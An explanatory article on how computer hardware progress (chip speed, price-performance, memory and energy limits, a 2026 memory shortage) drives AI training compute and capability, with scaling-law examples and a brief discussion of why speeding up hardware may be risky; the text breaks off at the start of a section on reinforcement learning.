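# Computer Hardware Progress: How It Drives AI Capabilities and Why Speeding It Up May Be Especially Risky

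## What is hardware progress?

Hardware progress is improvement in what a computer chip can do per second, per dollar or per watt of electricity. A new chip that does twice the arithmetic of its predecessor at the same price counts as hardware progress, but buying a second copy of the old chip does not, even though it also doubles the buyer's arithmetic. Hardware progress matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because today's leading AI systems take very large amounts of computation to build, and the price of computation affects how large a system a developer can build and how widely it can run that system.

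### What a chip does for a neural network

Most of these systems are neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, loosely modelled on brain neurons, with connections that carry numbers from one layer to the next. Each connection has a strength, called a weight or parameter. A picture or sentence enters the network as a list of numbers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by the weight of the connection that carried it, adds up the products and passes on the total after a small adjustment. Nearly all of the computation is multiplication and addition. *All About Rooflines*, from the engineering guide *How To Scale Your Model*, describes a deep learning model as, in effect, a collection of multiplications of matrices, which are grids of numbers.

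One such multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP ("floating-point" refers to the way computers store numbers with a fractional part). Multiplying by a weight and adding the product to a running total takes two FLOP, so sending data through a network once takes about two FLOP per connection. A chip's speed in FLOP/s is the number of these operations it does each second. Chip makers often write this unit as "FLOPS", which is easy to confuse with the plural of FLOP.

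The multiplications within a layer of a neural network can be done at the same time, so a chip that does thousands of them at once finishes the layer far sooner than a chip that does them one by one. AI accelerators are chips built for this parallel arithmetic. *AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines them as chips that achieve high speed and efficiency on AI calculations at the expense of other calculations. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

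Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, shows how extensive this parallelism is. According to the technical note *peak FLOPS*, the chip has 528 small circuits for matrix arithmetic, each of which does 512 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle, and the clock runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. Counting each step as two FLOP, that comes to about 989 trillion FLOP/s.

This figure is a maximum. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the research institute's guide to its database of AI models, estimates that training jobs on many chips typically reach 30 to 50 per cent of it. One reason, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, is that the arithmetic circuits stand idle while they wait for numbers to arrive from memory or from other chips. Memory has also sped up more slowly than arithmetic, so a chip with twice the peak speed of its predecessor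 may deliver less than twice the useful work.

The ceiling also depends on how precisely the chip stores its numbers. The H100 figure above is for numbers of 16 binary digits, or bits. With 8-bit numbers, the same chip does about twice as many operations a second, but each is less precise. Some of the apparent gain in hardware speed comes from switching to shorter numbers, and Epoch AI's totals for training don't correct for this.

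### Training and inference

A neural network starts out with weights that are useless. Training is the process that makes them useful: the developer feeds the network examples, an algorithm measures how wrong each output is, and it then adjusts the weights so that the next output is a little less wrong. Working out the adjustments takes about twice as much arithmetic as producing the output. A full training step thus costs about three times as much as simply running the network, or six FLOP per weight for each piece of data. For language models this gives a widely used rule of thumb:

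training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one, and compute is the amount of computation available or used, usually counted in FLOP. People also use "compute" loosely for the chips themselves. For a hypothetical but realistic model with 200 billion parameters that passes once through 10 trillion tokens of text, the rule gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the main phase of frontier training runs as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs or TPUs.

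Inference is the use of the finished model after training, for example to plan a trip. It doesn't adjust the weights, so it takes only about two FLOP per parameter for each token. The invented model would need about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for a 1,000-token answer, and could give about 30 billion such answers before inference had used as much compute as training.

That gap has narrowed in one respect. Bengio and colleagues point out that newer "reasoning" systems need more compute at the time of use because they write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Training and inference run largely on the same kinds of chip, so a better accelerator usually makes both cheaper.

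### Better chips, more chips, better algorithms

An AI developer that wants a more capable system can use better chips, buy more chips or find better algorithms. News reports often run these together under "more computing power". The first two belong to a single identity:

**compute used = price-performance × money spent on chips × running time × share of peak speed achieved**

Price-performance is the computing speed that each dollar spent on chips buys, measured in FLOP/s per dollar. Multiplying it by the money spent gives the chips' combined peak speed. Multiplying that by the running time in seconds gives the most FLOP the chips could do, and the last term scales this down to the FLOP they actually do. The identity is true by definition, so it does not show which factor has grown.

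Suppose a developer spends $100 million on H100s. Epoch AI's *Methodology* reports average prices of roughly $25,000 to $30,000 for the chip and its close successor; at the lower price the money buys 4,000 of them, at about 40 billion FLOP/s per dollar. The developer runs them for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40 per cent of peak speed:

40 billion × 100 million × 7.8 million × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

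This is just enough to train the hypothetical model of 200 billion parameters. Suppose the developer wants twice as much compute. It can buy another 4,000 chips for another $100 million, run the same chips for 180 days, or wait for a chip with twice the price-performance and spend the original $100 million on that. All three options provide the same total FLOP, but only the last is hardware progress.

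A real example shows the gain in chip speed, leaving price aside. OpenAI trained iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image-generating model ImageGPT, in roughly 2,500 V100-days. The V100 is an earlier Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s. Assuming the chips ran at 30 per cent of peak speed, Epoch AI estimates that the training took 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. H100s running at the same share of their peak speed would need about 316 chip-days.

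However, a faster chip doesn't always do more arithmetic per dollar. Amazon's Trainium2 accelerator has about two-thirds of the H100's peak speed, but *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) cites an estimate that each one costs Amazon about $4,000, against more than $20,000 for an H100. On those figures, the Trainium2 does over three times as much arithmetic per dollar. But this compares Amazon's own cost with a price that includes Nvidia's large profit. Price-performance can therefore improve without any advance in engineering, because a seller cuts its margin or a large buyer designs its own chips. A shortage can likewise hold it back.

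The identity simplifies in other ways too. Chips need servers, cables, buildings and electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre as a whole draws roughly twice as much power as its chips. Where power is scarcer than money, performance per watt may matter more than performance per dollar. Many developers also rent chips. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as relying mostly on capacity from cloud companies, in which case their "money spent on chips" reaches the chip makers through those companies.

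The factors are also not fully independent. In Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a 2023 forecasting exercise, a chip's useful life depends on how fast its successors improve. Owners replace a chip after three years if speeds grow by 30 per cent a year, but after twelve if progress stops. These figures are modelling assumptions, not measurements, but the mechanism is plausible because faster progress makes replacements cheaper and existing chips obsolete sooner.

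Companies own chips of different generations and makes, so analysts usually measure their total computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates the total for each type of chip by dividing the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The calculation uses peak speeds from specification sheets, and real performance can differ.

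It also does not separate better chips from more chips. A company's total in H100-equivalents rises whether it replaces old chips with better ones or adds more of the same chips. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That figure alone does not show how much of the capacity came from better chips and how much from a larger budget. The same page attributes the growth of training compute to more chips, longer training runs and better chips, and puts the growth in chip performance per dollar at about 49 per cent a year since 2023.

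Algorithmic progress means reaching the same AI performance with less compute, through better methods or better data. It does not appear in the identity because it changes how much a given amount of compute can achieve. One example is the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which current language models use. Another is removing poor text from the training data.

To put hardware and algorithms on one scale, researchers use effective compute, which is the compute actually used multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since some reference date. Suppose a developer used 10²⁵ FLOP for a system two years ago and uses 2 × 10²⁵ today, and any given result now takes a third of the compute it took then. With twice the compute and algorithms three times as efficient, the new system should perform about as well as one that would have needed 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the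 old methods. Effective compute depends on the reference date, so the same run has a different value measured against the methods of 2020 than against those of 2024.

Multiplying hardware gains by software gains is a simplification. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* discusses an experiment that compared a modern transformer with an LSTM at several sizes of training run. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If that pattern is general, no single number describes how much an algorithm improves efficiency, because some algorithms deliver their full benefit only to developers with a lot of compute. Better chips would then make existing algorithms more valuable, and any split of progress between hardware and software would be partly a matter of convention.

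### Differential technological development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper. He reasoned that people probably cannot stop a technology with large commercial potential, but they can influence how fast it develops and perhaps the order in which technologies arrive. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. The standard example is developing vaccines before biological weapons.

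Sorting technologies in this way is hard. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, works through cases on which thoughtful people disagree. A missile shield protects its owner, but it may also make that owner readier to strike first. Another case is Bostrom's own 2002 list, which named information technology among the things to pursue vigorously. It also favoured getting superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) early, because he expected it to help with other dangers. Nielsen suspects that few people today would class work on superintelligence as protective.

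Bostrom and others have since argued nearly the opposite about computer hardware. They claim that faster hardware progress may be worse for safety than faster progress in most other fields, because it could make powerful AI arrive sooner and more suddenly, when it is less well understood, and make it available to more people. "Safety" here means the chance of getting through the arrival of very capable AI without a catastrophe. Because the claim is comparative, someone could accept it and still think that cheaper chips do more good than harm. The claim is also specifically about price-performance, so a company that buys more of the same chips increases its compute without any hardware progress.

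## How fast has computing become cheaper?

Since the 1940s, the amount of computation a dollar buys has grown about tenfold every five to eight years. The longest record comes from the economist William Nordhaus, whose *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) compares calculation by hand, mechanical calculators and electronic computers. Nordhaus found that performance had improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion over calculation by hand, depending on the standard of comparison. Most of the gain came after progress sped up around the Second World War, when electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones.

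The pace has varied since then. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reported in *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) that FLOP/s per dollar had grown tenfold about every 7.7 years since the 1940s, or 35 per cent a year. It grew faster in the 25 years before 2015, about tenfold every four years. But in the last six to eight of those years growth slowed to tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or 15 to 26 per cent a year. The slowdown came soon after chip makers lost one of the two main benefits of making transistors smaller.

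### Smaller transistors

Chip makers build arithmetic circuits from electrical switches called transistors. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* that the number of transistors and other components on the most economical chip was doubling every year. He expected this to continue for a decade, and in 1975 he lowered the forecast to a doubling every two years. Engineers have had to work harder and harder to sustain this trend, which is usually called Moore's law.

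The first benefit of smaller transistors is lower cost. Chip makers print transistors with light, billions at a time, on a disc of silicon. If they make each transistor half as long and half as wide, four times as many fit on the disc, and if the disc costs the same to process, each transistor costs a quarter as much. In recent generations, processing a disc has become much more expensive, so the cost of a transistor has fallen more slowly than the number of transistors on a chip has risen.

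The second benefit was speed without extra heat. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained it in 1974. Suppose engineers divide a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor, *k*. The energy that it takes to switch the transistor is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) times the square of the voltage:

**energy per switch ∝ capacitance × voltage²**

Capacitance falls by a factor of *k* and the squared voltage by *k*², so the energy falls by *k*³. The smaller transistor can also switch *k* times as often, so its power falls by *k*². Its area also falls by *k*², so the heat per square millimetre stays the same. With *k* = 1.4, each new generation put twice as many transistors in the same area and ran them 1.4 times as fast, without producing more heat.

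This "Dennard scaling" broke down around 2005. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leak grows at least tenfold each time engineers lower the voltage that turns it on by a tenth of a volt. Once leakage made up a large part of a chip's power use, engineers could not lower the voltage much further. At a fixed voltage, the energy per switch falls only by a factor of *k*. A transistor that switches *k* times as often then uses as much power as its larger predecessor, so twice as many of them in the same area give off twice the heat.

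Chip makers therefore stopped raising clock speeds. Intel's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 billion cycles a second in 2004, about twice the clock speed of an H100. Transistors kept shrinking, however, and designers used the extra ones to build more circuits that work in parallel. This helps neural networks a great deal because much of their arithmetic can be done at the same time, but it does little for programs in which each step depends on the previous one. GPUs already had a suitable design, because computing the colours of a million pixels also takes many independent calculations.

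### Specialised circuits and shorter numbers

Two further gains came from changing what the transistors do. The first was the tensor core, a circuit for matrix arithmetic that Nvidia introduced with the V100 in 2017. An ordinary GPU circuit fetches an instruction and a fresh set of numbers for each multiply-and-add step. A V100 tensor core multiplies two four-by-four blocks of numbers, doing all 64 steps at once and using each number four times. This saves energy as well as time, because moving numbers often takes more energy than multiplying them. Mark Horowitz estimated in *Computing's Energy Problem* (2014) that a 32-bit multiplication on an older chip took about 4 trillionths of a joule, while fetching a 32-bit number from external memory took about 640 trillionths. *Latest Trends in Machine Learning Hardware Performance* (Adrian, 2025) reproduces an Epoch AI analysis in which 16-bit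 arithmetic on tensor cores is about ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

The other gain came from using shorter numbers. A multiplication circuit works somewhat like long multiplication on paper, where every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so halving the number of digits cuts the circuit to about a quarter of its size. It also halves the data the chip has to move. In practice, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed. Neural networks still work with less precise numbers because small errors in individual weights usually don't change the output much.

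Neither lower-precision number formats nor tensor cores can keep providing such gains for long. AI formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and a 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. The three halvings from 32 bits to 4 have brought a speed-up of roughly eight times, and two more would reach a single bit. Epoch AI judges that the easy gains were mostly gone by 2025. Designers can enlarge tensor cores, but they can only once move matrix arithmetic from general circuits to specialized ones. Smaller transistors have been the main source of gains that engineers could repeat every few years, so the past decade's trend includes some improvements that the next decade may not match.

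### Chip purchases from 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI provides the most useful estimate for the chips that AI companies buy. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 per cent more performance each year, after inflation. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 36 to 66 per cent. At 49 per cent a year, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years.

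To get this figure, Epoch took 24 chips for which it had both sales and price estimates. For each quarter it added up the performance of all the chips sold and divided by the total spent on them:

**performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)**

Performance here is a chip's peak number of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score, so the measure leaves out most of the gain from shorter numbers. The formula gives more weight to chips that buyers spent more on, so a very cost-effective chip that hardly anyone buys has little effect on the result.

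Performance per dollar rose from about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in the first quarter of 2023 to about 1.4 × 10¹² in the last quarter of 2025. Comparing only those two quarters gives growth of about 40 per cent a year. The 49 per cent figure comes from a trend line through all twelve quarters.

The rise was very uneven. Until mid-2024 performance per dollar grew by only 6 per cent a year, because most of the money went on the H100 and its close relative, the H200, whose prices barely fell. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. By the last quarter of 2025 the two main Blackwell products, the GB200 and GB300, took nearly four-fifths of the spending that Epoch tracked:

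| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Spending, last quarter of 2025 | Price used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100/H200 | 1.00 | $0.6 billion | sale price |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | $15.5 billion | sale price |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | $32.0 billion | sale price |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | $1.3 billion | cost to Amazon |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | $1.6 billion | cost to Google |

The growth rate depends a good deal on where the series starts and ends, because three years include only one large change of generation. But a longer comparison gives the estimate some support. After inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance, so it is about 37 times as cost-effective. That is growth of 49 per cent a year over nine years, the same as the estimate.

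The figure of 37 is probably too high. According to Nvidia's specifications, the GB300 is about 1.5 times as fast as the GB200 with 4-bit numbers but no faster with 8-bit numbers, and Epoch's score for the GB300 appears to use the 4-bit speed. With the 8-bit speed, the factor would be about 25, or 43 per cent a year, so a developer that trains in 8 bits gains less from the newest chip than the figure of 37 suggests.

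The series also leaves out servers, networks, buildings and electricity, and it uses speeds from specification sheets. It assigns most chips a single price, so later discounts or surcharges don't appear. The last two rows of the table use the owners' own costs, which makes those chips look cheaper relative to the others.

### Why other estimates differ

Estimates of hardware progress range from about 14 to 60 per cent a year, mostly because they measure different things. In *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS*, AI Impacts estimated that GPU prices were falling at rates that would give a tenfold gain in computing per dollar in 17 years for 32-bit arithmetic (14 per cent a year), 10 years for 16-bit arithmetic (26 per cent), and 5 years for 16-bit arithmetic that fuses multiplication and addition (58 per cent). All three estimates are for GPUs over roughly the same period.

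Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses peak 32-bit speed. This keeps old and new chips comparable, but it misses most of the benefit of tensor cores and shorter number formats, which have given AI developers their largest gains. Other series leave out price. For example, Rahman (2024) found in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that the 16-bit speed of AI hardware grew by 36 per cent a year per chip. Some of that growth comes from putting more silicon in each chip, which raises its price.

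Some comparisons use different number formats for the two chips. According to Epoch AI, the H100 cost six times as much as the P100 and does 17 times as much computation per dollar, which implies that it is about 100 times as fast. With 16-bit numbers on both chips, however, it is only about 50 times as fast. The difference probably comes from comparing shorter numbers on the H100 with longer ones on the P100. With 16-bit numbers on both chips, and each chip at its launch price, the gain per dollar would be eight or nine times rather than 17.

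Epoch's overview also gives a slower long-run rate: performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or grown 32 per cent a year. This is below the lower end of the interval for 2023 to 2025. Progress may have been unusually fast in the recent period, or its one large jump may have raised the average. A rate of 30 to 50 per cent a year is a reasonable summary of the evidence on purchase prices.

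Peak speed can also understate progress. Epoch AI's index of inference performance counts memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. On that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while its peak computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. Newer chips' performance on this kind of work improved faster than their peak FLOP/s.

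Rental prices, unlike purchase prices, include electricity, buildings and the owner's profit, and they respond quickly to supply and demand. Epoch puts the purchase price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of 13 per cent. The price of renting the same chip for a year fell by over 40 per cent between early 2023 and October 2025, according to figures from the *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* by SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm.

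### Limits on further progress

Memory already limits much of the work that AI chips do. In the analysis that Adrian reproduces, AI hardware speed doubles every 2.3 years, but memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from its memory, doubles only every 4.1 years. At those rates, arithmetic becomes about 20 times as fast in ten years, and memory about five times as fast.

The effect is largest in inference. A model with 30 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers takes up 60 gigabytes. To produce one token for one user, an H100 must read all of it from memory, which takes about 18 milliseconds at 3.35 trillion bytes a second. The arithmetic, at two FLOP per parameter, takes about 0.06 milliseconds at peak speed. The arithmetic circuits are therefore idle more than 99 per cent of the time, and doubling their speed would make almost no difference to the user.

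Operators get round this by serving many users at once, so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. But the chip still has to read the stored data for each user's conversation separately. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an analysis by the venture capital firm Wing, reports that peak computing speed grew about 60,000-fold over two decades, while memory bandwidth grew 100-fold. The first figure must combine several of the gains described above, including shorter numbers, but Epoch also found that computing speed grew faster than memory bandwidth.

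Designers have responded with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. The short distance allows thousands of parallel connections and reduces the energy needed to move each bit. But HBM is hard to make and is the most expensive component of an AI chip.

Energy is another limit. An H100 running at full power and peak speed uses about 0.7 trillionths of a joule per 16-bit operation. Epoch AI estimates that energy efficiency improves by roughly 40 per cent a year, which would mean doubling in about two years, but it also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years. Its own example fits the slower rate better. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, from 2020, which is an improvement of 32 per cent a year.

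Energy efficiency is still some way from its physical limit. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu added up the minimum energy used by transistor switching, signals in wires and leakage, and estimated that current types of chip could become about 200 times as efficient as they were in 2023. If efficiency improved by 30 to 40 per cent a year, reaching that limit would take 16 to 20 years. The estimate is very uncertain, and progress would probably slow well before the limit as further improvements became harder to find.

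Transistors are getting close to the scale of atoms. Silicon atoms are about a quarter of a nanometre apart, and some insulating layers are only a few atoms thick, so electrons can tunnel through them. The control electrode of a modern transistor is still more than ten nanometres long, because names such as "3-nanometre process" are marketing labels rather than measurements. Some parts of a chip have nearly stopped shrinking. The cells for on-chip memory hardly got smaller between the 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips. Nvidia partly made up for this in Blackwell by joining two pieces of silicon, each about as large as current machines can print, which makes the chip faster but doesn't make silicon cheaper.

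### The shortage of 2026

Rented computation cost more in 2026 than in late 2025. Demand grew faster than supply, and memory was one of the main bottlenecks. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and a similar share of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors, but only about 12 per cent of the advanced logic chips. Memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52 to 63 per cent between early 2024 and late 2025, according to Epoch AI, although the widest error ranges for the two figures overlap.

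The shortage spread to ordinary memory (DRAM) because HBM and DRAM compete for the same production capacity, as Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025) explains. The market research firm TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise by 18 to 23 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. They rose by 45 to 50 per cent, and Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026) reports a forecast of another 90 to 95 per cent for the following quarter. Prices then rose by about 80 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and about 40 per cent in the third, according to IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026).

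Together these would make memory about seven times as expensive within a year. The average buyer probably paid less, because the industry's quarterly revenue grew by a factor of only 3.6, from $53.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures in 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026). Long-term contracts with price caps explain part of the difference.

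Rental prices for AI chips began rising at about the same time. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. It attributes the rise to a jump in demand for AI services and to server makers raising their prices by more than their memory costs had risen, which led some operators to delay or cancel new capacity. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the H100 cost $2.74 an hour in transactions and $3.53 in advertised offers.

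At $2.74 an hour, a dollar buys over a third less H100 time than at $1.70, though the comparison is rough because the October figures come from a different sample. The price rise since October 2025 has undone most of the earlier fall, so a dollar buys only slightly more H100 time than in the first half of 2023, when one-year contracts cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour.

Data providers disagree about how much rental prices for the newer chips have risen. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that rents for Nvidia's B200 have risen 120 per cent since January, compared with 35 per cent for the H100. The Russian article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) uses another index, on which the B200 rose from just under $5 an hour in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 in August, while the H100 rose from just under $2 to nearly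 $3.

Even on this milder index, switching to a newer chip did not make up for the higher prices. The B200 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak 16-bit speed, but a customer who rented an H100 in January and a B200 in August would have got about a fifth less peak arithmetic per dollar from the B200. The B200 also has faster memory and supports 4-bit numbers, so the customer may still have got more for their money on some inference work.

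Buyers of new chips may have done better than renters. Epoch's price-performance series stops at the end of 2025 because its later sales estimates are incomplete, and Nvidia has since begun shipping its next generation, Rubin. Nvidia also seems to have absorbed some of the higher costs. It expected its gross margin to fall from 74.8 per cent to between 71 and 72 per cent, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). That may not last, because the German stock-market report *Nvidia Aktie* says the company was still filling orders on old terms and would apply new prices from its next financial year.

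The price of using AI, by contrast, has fallen. Observer reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November 2026 that token prices had fallen by nearly 60 per cent since May, even though customers renewing rentals of older chips were paying up to twice their original rate. Nvidia has an interest in presenting its chips as good value, but the two trends are compatible. Tokens get cheaper when a smaller model can do the same job or when software makes better use of a chip, even if the chip itself doesn't get cheaper.

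The shortage has raised the price of computation but has not reduced chips' performance, so much of the increase could reverse if supply catches up. The shortage may still affect the design of future chips. IT之家 relays reports that Nvidia is considering cutting the memory stacks on its planned Rubin Ultra chip from 12 layers to 8. Each chip would have a third less memory, but the same memory supply would be enough for 50 per cent more chips.

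## How does more computation make AI more capable?

Long before today's neural networks, some forecasters thought that machines would match human intelligence once computers were about as powerful as the brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that did a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second. He expected cheap computers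 to reach that speed in the 2020s.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used Moravec's figure as a lower bound and estimated an upper bound by counting the brain's signals. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 connections, and each connection carries about 100 signals a second. Assuming five bits per signal, he got roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. He expected the fastest supercomputers to reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. He also guessed that by about 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about the brain for programmers to imitate how it learns.

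The hardware forecasts held up well. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At $25,000 for an H100, $1,000 now buys about 4 × 10¹³ operations a second, which is within a factor of three of Moravec's figure. (A 16-bit multiplication is not quite the same thing as one of Moravec's instructions, so the comparison is loose.)

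But Blue Gene/L did not lead to human-level AI, and Bostrom noted in 2005 that AI had seen no dramatic breakthrough. One problem with the brain comparison is that it estimates only the speed needed to run a mind, and training takes far more computation. Even at full speed, Blue Gene/L would have needed almost 1,500 years to train the hypothetical 200-billion-parameter model described earlier.

Bostrom was also wrong about the software. He thought backpropagation, the standard method of calculating how to adjust each weight in a network, worked for a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. Developers now use it to train networks with hundreds of billions of weights, and they did not first have to work out how the brain learns. The estimates also depended heavily on the method used. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had earlier scaled up from the retina by number of neurons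 and got a figure ten times lower.

Moravec's other claim has held up better. He argued that AI improves at the same pace as the computers AI researchers use, which don't always improve as fast as computers in general. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became about 100,000 times as powerful, but the typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions a second because researchers kept buying cheaper machines. After 1990 their computing power doubled every year, and programs began to read text and recognise speech. The timing fits his claim, although researchers' methods were also improving.

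### Larger training runs

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. It gives a probability to every possible token, and its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower loss means better prediction. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of many sizes and found that loss fell smoothly as they increased the number of parameters, the amount of text or the compute. Ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11 per cent. Researchers call such a relationship a scaling law.

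The same researchers also worked out how to divide a compute budget. Training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations, so a developer can spend extra compute on a larger model or on more text. According to *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025), they recommended putting most of it into a larger model, with 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens for ten times the compute. Two years after that recommendation, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) concluded from more than 400 training runs that parameters and tokens should instead grow equally. The researchers tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that used the same compute as the older Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text and did better on a wide range of tasks.

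Their formula for the loss needed correcting as well. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data from a published chart and found that the original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected version, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, gives a best ratio of around 20:

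**loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / *N*^0.3478 + 2085.43 / *D*^0.3658**

The first term is a minimum that no amount of training can reduce, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as the model is trained on more text. The table applies the formula to Chinchilla and to two ways of using ten times as much compute.

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | FLOP per token when running |
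|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (5.9 × 10²³ FLOP) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 140 billion |
| Ten times the compute: larger model, more text | 220 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 440 billion |
| Ten times the compute: same model, more text | 70 billion | 14 trillion | 1.931 | 140 billion |

The larger model's loss is less than 3 per cent lower, though the part above the floor is a third lower. The typical probability of the right token rises from 13.9 to 14.6 per cent. This is a small gain per token for ten times the money, but it compounds over a text, so the larger model gives a typical 100-token passage nearly 200 times the probability that the smaller one does.

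The model in the last row of the table gets about four-fifths of the same improvement and costs no more to run than Chinchilla. This is why many developers now train on well over 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as deliberately overtraining small models to make them cheap to use.

It's hard to say how much a given fall in loss improves capability. The corrected formula puts Chinchilla's loss only about 0.02 below Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored over 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. The improvement in loss in the table is more than twice that size. One pair of models isn't enough to establish how exam scores change with loss, but it shows that small changes in loss can matter.

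All three runs in the table are also larger than the runs used to fit the formula, which had up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that formulas of this type often fit worse than other methods and lack theoretical support. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local descriptions of the data, with slopes that can differ from one range to another. The evidence supports the general pattern of steady but diminishing gains much better than it supports predictions to three decimal places.

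### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Developers now follow this first phase of training with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as maths problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. This uses a lot of compute because the model has to write out many attempts before it can learn from them.

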